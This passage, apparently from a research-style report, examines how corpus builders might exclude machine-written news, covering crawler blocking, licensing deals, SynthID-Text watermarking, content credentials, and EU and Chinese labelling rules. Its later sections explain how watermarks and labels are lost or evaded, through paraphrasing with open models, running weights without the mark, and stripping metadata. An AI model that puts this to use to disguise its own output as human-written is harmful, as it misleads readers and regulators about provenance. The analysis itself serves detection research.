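| Share whose servers refused a request labelled as Anthropic's ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |

The gap in blocking between reputable and misinformation sites grew quickly. In September 2023, 23% of reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 4.6% of misinformation sites. In July 2024, 26 reputable sites responded to reports from a month earlier that Perplexity's crawler had ignored robots.txt by switching from partly to fully blocking it.

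The May 2025 figures imply that about 1,763 reputable sites and 657 misinformation sites were open to Common Crawl. Misinformation sites make up 17% of the working sites in the study but 27% of the open ones. These percentages count every site equally, although a large newspaper has far more pages than most small conspiracy sites. The study's list is also mostly English and is not a random sample of the web.

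When the researchers sent requests under ClaudeBot's name, servers refused them about equally often on both kinds of site, as the bottom row of the table shows. For another Anthropic crawler name, the refusal rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Many owners of misinformation sites may never have thought about AI crawlers, even though their hosting companies block some of them. A comparison based only on robots.txt therefore makes misinformation sites look more open than they are.

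Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues could not see which pages ended up in any model's training text. Li and colleagues' study of state media provides some of that information. They found a sharp fall in independent broadcasters' pages in FineWeb, as one would expect if robots.txt rules were shaping the corpus.

OpenAI says it applies robots.txt rules for GPTBot to public datasets where it can. If it uses a site's current rules, a newspaper that blocks GPTBot today could also cause OpenAI to exclude articles that were crawled ten years ago.

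### Licensed news

Publishers that block crawlers can still sell their articles. In July 2026, FT Strategies, a consultancy owned by the *Financial Times*, compared the robots.txt files of 70 large publishers with publicly known deals. It found 48 relationships between publishers and technology companies, covering 30 publishers' domains. Of these relationships, 30 concerned AI or AI search, and the other 18 were for Google's and Apple's news services.

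These deals don't necessarily provide training text. A contract may cover pretraining, fine-tuning, live lookup, an archive or any combination, and the terms are usually secret. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra describes partnerships that may include the right to show articles to users, access to private archives, or both. It omits the partners' names and how much of their text the model trained on.

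Robots.txt files alone don't show whether a developer trains on a publisher's stories. AP and *TIME* both have agreements with OpenAI, but AP blocks OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, while *TIME* allows it. AP may be sending its stories through a private feed, or it may have kept them out of training altogether. Its stories also appear on newspapers' sites, where AP's robots.txt file has no effect.

Many publishers seem more willing to let chatbots look up their articles than train on them. In the sample, 39 of the 70 fully blocked GPTBot, but only 16 blocked OAI-SearchBot, which OpenAI uses for search. Lookup can bring a publisher readers and credit, while training usually brings neither. This arrangement works reasonably well for someone asking about today's news, but it doesn't help when a model answers without searching.

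Where a licence does cover training, the developer pays the publisher and gets text with a known source and date, perhaps including an archive from before 2022 that no crawler could reach. Using this text would be a more reliable way to avoid machine-written news than running a detector on crawled pages, though the publisher's recent articles could still include some that a model wrote. Licensing mainly disadvantages developers who can't afford it, including most of those who publish open corpora, and researchers, who can't inspect licensed text as they can FineWeb.

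Small newspapers gain little. Thirty publishers' domains equal less than 1% of the number of reputable sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' study (3,299), and FT Strategies looked only at large publishers. A county newspaper is unlikely to have a lawyer to negotiate with OpenAI. Blocking the crawlers keeps its reporting out of future training text but brings in no money, and allowing them lets developers train on that reporting without paying.

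## SynthID-Text, content credentials and labelling laws

A company that runs a language model can mark text while the model writes it. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced that Google's Gemini chatbot would do this. The method, called SynthID-Text, watermarks text with a statistical pattern in word choice that readers can't see but software can measure. If most machine-written news carried such a mark, a corpus builder could use it to recognise that news instead of relying on AI-text detectors such as Pangram, which judge style.

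### A tournament between words

Chatbot software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. SynthID-Text changes only the picking. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*:

1. The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a number called a seed.
2. From the seed, it calculates a score of 0 or 1 for every candidate token in each round of a tournament. Without the key, these scores look like coin tosses.
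3. It draws candidates using the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round goes through, and ties are random. The last one left becomes the next token.

Suppose a model has written "The county will close the bridge for" and three words could follow. With two rounds, the software draws four candidates.

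| Word | Model's probability | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Probability after the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repairs | 50% | 0 | 1 | 36% |
| maintenance | 30% | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| work | 20% | 1 | 1 | 44% |

If it draws "repairs", "maintenance", "repairs" and "work", in that order, "maintenance" beats the first "repairs" and "work" beats the second. In round 2, "work" beats "maintenance", so the article says the bridge will close for work. The last column covers all possible draws.

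After a different four tokens, the scores would favour different words. Averaged over all possible keys, each word's probability is unchanged, so the model doesn't use "work" more often in general.

To test an article, the detector recalculates the scores of the tokens that actually appear and averages them:

score = (1 / mT) × the sum of g over all m rounds and T tokens,

where g is a token's score in one round. The detector needs the key but not the language model, which makes it cheap to run. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text a little more.

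Longer texts are easier to classify because chance matters less in a larger average. Suppose the watermark raises the average to 0.52, the tournament has 30 rounds, as in most of the researchers' experiments, and the detector may wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. If the scores vary independently, the results are:

| Length | Score needed for a flag | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.530 | 22% |
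| 200 tokens | 0.515 | 78% |
| 600 tokens | 0.509 | 99.9% |

A 450-word council report has about 600 tokens, which is long enough for watermarking, but its content may weaken the watermark. When a model is almost certain that "Road" follows "Mill", nearly all the candidates are the same word, so the tournament has little to choose between. Google DeepMind warns that the watermark is weaker in factual answers for this reason. An earnings report full of names and figures would probably carry a weaker watermark than an essay of the same length. Dathathri and colleagues add that more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, which also weakens the watermark.

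Google tested the watermark on real users by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Over about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within chance. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably harm the answers, but the experiment didn't test how well the watermark can be detected.

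### After rewriting or translation

Most publishers change a chatbot's text before they publish it. In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) altered watermarked texts and tested whether the watermark could still be detected. They used 200 watermarked and 200 unwatermarked texts, each 200 tokens long, and a small model with 1.3 billion weights.

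| Change to the marked text | Marked texts detected | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Synonyms for up to 30% of words | 98% | 0.5% |
| Synonyms for up to 70% of words | 82% | 3.5% |
| Light paraphrase | 92% | 12.5% |
| Light paraphrase with some reordering | 89.5% | 23% |
| Ten times as much unmarked text added | 99.5% | 53% |

The detection rates make the detector look better than it is, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score for each row, and after a paraphrase that threshold produced many false alarms. Suppose a corpus builder tests 1,000 news articles, of which 910 were written by people and 90 were watermarked and then lightly paraphrased. At the rates in the fourth row, the detector would correctly flag 83 articles and wrongly flag 114.

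A stricter test gave much worse results. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), the detector could also return "uncertain", and it confidently recognised only about 20% of unaltered SynthID texts. After those 59 recognised texts were paraphrased, it confidently recognised only one. The "uncertain" option probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, since Han and colleagues forced a yes or no.

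Translation is a particular problem for news, because many content farms translate other outlets' stories. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* cites an earlier study in which the detection rate fell to 23.2% after translation. Han and colleagues translated watermarked English texts into another language and back. Detection worsened most when the other language was Chinese and least when it was Japanese, so a language's distance from English doesn't explain the differences. They suspect that poor translations damage the watermark more than good ones.

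Like a flag from Pangram, a watermark doesn't show how much of an article a model wrote. A chatbot that only proofreads a reporter's story writes the whole text out again, so its output can carry the watermark.

### Who can run the detector

The detector works only for someone who has the key or access to a service that uses it. In August 2026, a Google employee said in the developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* that text from the Gemini API had no watermark, then corrected this and said it did. A later reply from Google confirmed that no public tool can test text from its hosted models for the watermark. Google has published SynthID-Text's code, but the published detector finds only watermarks made with the user's own keys.

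Anthropic now watermarks text too, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support the watermark, including Claude Fable 5.2. On some older models, the mark is unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control random sampling. The detector is in private preview for regulators, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers and similar groups, and for selected companies that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI mainly marked images and audio in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

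Google and Anthropic could therefore search their crawls for their own models' writing, though neither has said it does. A university building an open corpus might get access to some detectors, but it isn't clear that a rival AI company would qualify for any.

Even with full access, a builder would have to test every page once for each company's watermark. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked pages, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would flag nearly 10%. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) suggests a central service that would pass a text to every participating company's detector. A builder would no longer have to apply to each of those companies separately, but the false alarms would remain, and the service depends on an agreement between competitors.

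### A trace in the next model

If watermarked articles enter a training corpus, the model trained on them can pick up part of the watermark's pattern. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call this radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They had Llama 2 write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a watermark that favours a quarter of the vocabulary at each step. The previous two tokens and a secret key determine which quarter. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model with 7 billion weights on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked pairs.

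To look for the trace, they gave the new model marked text and checked how often its predictions fell in the favoured quarter. A model that had never trained on marked text should score 25%. Over 225,000 predictions, chance would move that figure by only about 0.1 percentage points, so even 26% would be overwhelming evidence that the model had trained on such text. The researchers also had to avoid counting repeated word sequences, because otherwise the test flagged models that had seen no marked text.

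When the researchers had access to the model's internal predictions, the test worked with only 5% of the training text marked and without any of the actual training examples. The odds of such a high score arising by chance were below 1 in 100,000. When they could see only the model's answers, as with most commercial chatbots, they needed at least 10% marked text. Further training on human writing weakened the trace but didn't erase it.

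The result may not carry over well to SynthID-Text. When the watermark depended on the previous four tokens, as SynthID-Text's does, the trace almost disappeared in the test that used only the new model's answers, even though all the training text was watermarked. Four-token sequences repeat less often than shorter ones, so the model has fewer chances to learn what follows them. The experiment also tested fine-tuning on about 14 million tokens, not pretraining on trillions.

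The trace that watermarked text leaves in a model can be detected only after training, which is too late to help someone building a corpus. It doesn't show which pages to remove, and anyone who has the watermark key could test the pages directly. The trace is more useful to a company that wants to know whether a competitor has trained on its chatbot's output.

### What a signature proves

Watermarks are hard to see and imprecise. A content credential, which is a signed record attached to a file, is precise but easy to lose. Content credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies.

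Suppose the county newspaper signs its bridge report. Its software calculates a hash of the article, a short string of characters that changes if even one letter changes. It puts the hash in a record with other statements, such as the publisher's name, the time and whether an AI tool helped. It signs the record with a private key, and a certificate links that key to the newspaper. A reader's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has changed the vote from "four to three" to "five to two", the check fails.

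A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly this content. A signed report of a council vote could still be false or written by a machine. A content farm could get a certificate in its own name and sign an invented story by an invented reporter.

Text extraction usually removes the credential. A tool like the one FineWeb uses keeps the body of the article and discards the rest of the file, including the signed record. Saving the record with the extracted text wouldn't help if the signature covered the whole page, because the extracted text lacks the menus and formatting and so has a different hash. A corpus builder would have to check the signature on the raw page before extraction and attach the result to the extracted text as a label. If the page only links to a credential stored elsewhere, the crawler may not have fetched it.

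Plain text copied from a chatbot has no place to store a signed record. Anthropic attaches credentials to files such as images and relies on the watermark for text. Some methods hide a mark in unusual Unicode characters, but Han and colleagues note that reformatting easily removes them. According to Puccetti, signed metadata can't be forged, but anyone can remove it.

Signatures would help more with finding trustworthy articles than with finding machine-written ones. If reliable newspapers signed their work, a builder could keep signed pages from newsrooms it trusts, and might notice when an old site's articles carried a different certificate. But someone who bought the site could also get its signing key. The many newspapers that sign nothing would also look the same as content farms.

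### The EU's rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to make sure that software can recognise their output as machine-made. It also requires publishers that use AI to disclose machine-written text on matters of public interest.

Shortly before the rules took effect, lawmakers gave AI systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output, according to the law firm COBALT. The amending regulation came into force on July 27, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the extension didn't cover the other duties in the article. By December 5 both rules applied in full.

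Content already in circulation before August 2 needs no mark. New crawls for training corpora will keep collecting machine-written articles from 2023, 2024 and 2025, most of them unmarked.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can comply. Files that can hold metadata need both a signed record and a watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark, and very short text is exempt. Providers must offer a free detector, but they may restrict the one for plain text to verified experts, because it is less reliable and could mislead the public. They must give researchers, journalists and fact-checkers free use without volume limits, but that list does not include commercial corpus builders.

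Signing the code is voluntary, but marking is mandatory. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories for marking. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese companies that release widely used open models, are not on the list. Among the 192 signatories of the section for publishers and other users of AI, the recognisable news outlets are mostly Lithuanian or Greek, such as Delfi and Dimokratia.gr.

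Under a large exception to the disclosure rule, a publisher need not label a machine-written article if someone holds editorial responsibility for it and it has gone through human review or editorial control. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the Commission expects a substantive review, not a quick glance, and that the exception no longer applies if AI significantly changes the article after approval. The firm also describes the subjects covered by the rule as broad, including politics, public administration and health, so the rule would almost certainly cover an article about a council closing a bridge.

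A newspaper can therefore publish a chatbot's draft without a label if its editor properly checks it. This exception is sensible for readers, who mainly need someone to take responsibility for the facts, but it means that people building a corpus may collect unlabelled articles that are entirely machine-written. Brown Brothers Media promised in its guidelines that a human editor would approve every article, and a company that actually did this could claim the exception for everything it published.

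Publishers outside the EU are also covered if they foresee people in the EU using the text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude cases where content reaches Europe by routes the publisher could neither foresee nor control. A small American newspaper with no European readers in mind could probably argue that it is exempt. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

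Even a proper label may not reach the training corpus. A text-extraction tool would probably keep a sentence such as "AI wrote this article" in the body of the text, but drop an icon or a banner above the headline.

The AI Act's public summary of training data helps even less, because the form has no field for how many of the crawled pages a model wrote. A developer could therefore fill it in completely without checking.

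### China's labels

China's rules are stricter as written. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and the measures took effect that September. They require a visible label, which for text means a notice at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between. They also require a label in the file's metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a reference number.

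Platforms that distribute content must check for the metadata and tell readers whether an item is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. The measures also forbid removing or forging labels. But a provider may supply text without the visible label if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

Of these legal tools, the visible Chinese notice is the easiest for a corpus builder to use. It can survive text extraction, which discards the metadata label with the rest of the file, and a corpus builder could find it without a key by searching for the usual phrases. However, platforms do much of the checking, and much Chinese platform content is inside apps that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't reach. The search would also miss articles if website owners deleted the notice before publishing them. The measures wouldn't cover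 most of the state-coordinated news that Waight and colleagues traced, because people wrote it.

### Content farms with open models

None of these tools works well against an operator who runs an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. SynthID-Text adds its watermark as software picks each word, and someone who runs the model on their own computer controls that software, so they can leave the watermark out. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarking on such models is difficult.

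Developers could instead build the mark into the weights, as Puccetti recommends for open models. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) shows that a model can learn to produce watermarked text without special software. But the model lost this ability after further training on normal text. An operator might remove the mark unintentionally, for example by training the model to imitate a newspaper's style.

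Operators can also have an open model paraphrase the output of a marked commercial one, which would probably add less than a cent to the cost of an article. The law may apply to these operators, since the Commission's guidelines count a company as a provider if it modifies a model and uses it under its own name. To enforce it, regulators would first have to find out who runs the site.

Watermarks could still remove some machine-written news. Suppose a builder with access to every detector has 1,000 new articles, of which models wrote 240. Half of those 240 came from watermarked models, and a third of that half lost their marks through rewriting or translation. If the detectors catch 95% of the 80 that are still marked, the builder can delete 76 articles. The machine-written share falls from 24% to about 18%, ignoring false alarms. The 164 machine-written articles left include every one from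 an unmarked open model, so the deleted articles came mostly from people who weren't trying to hide their use of a model.
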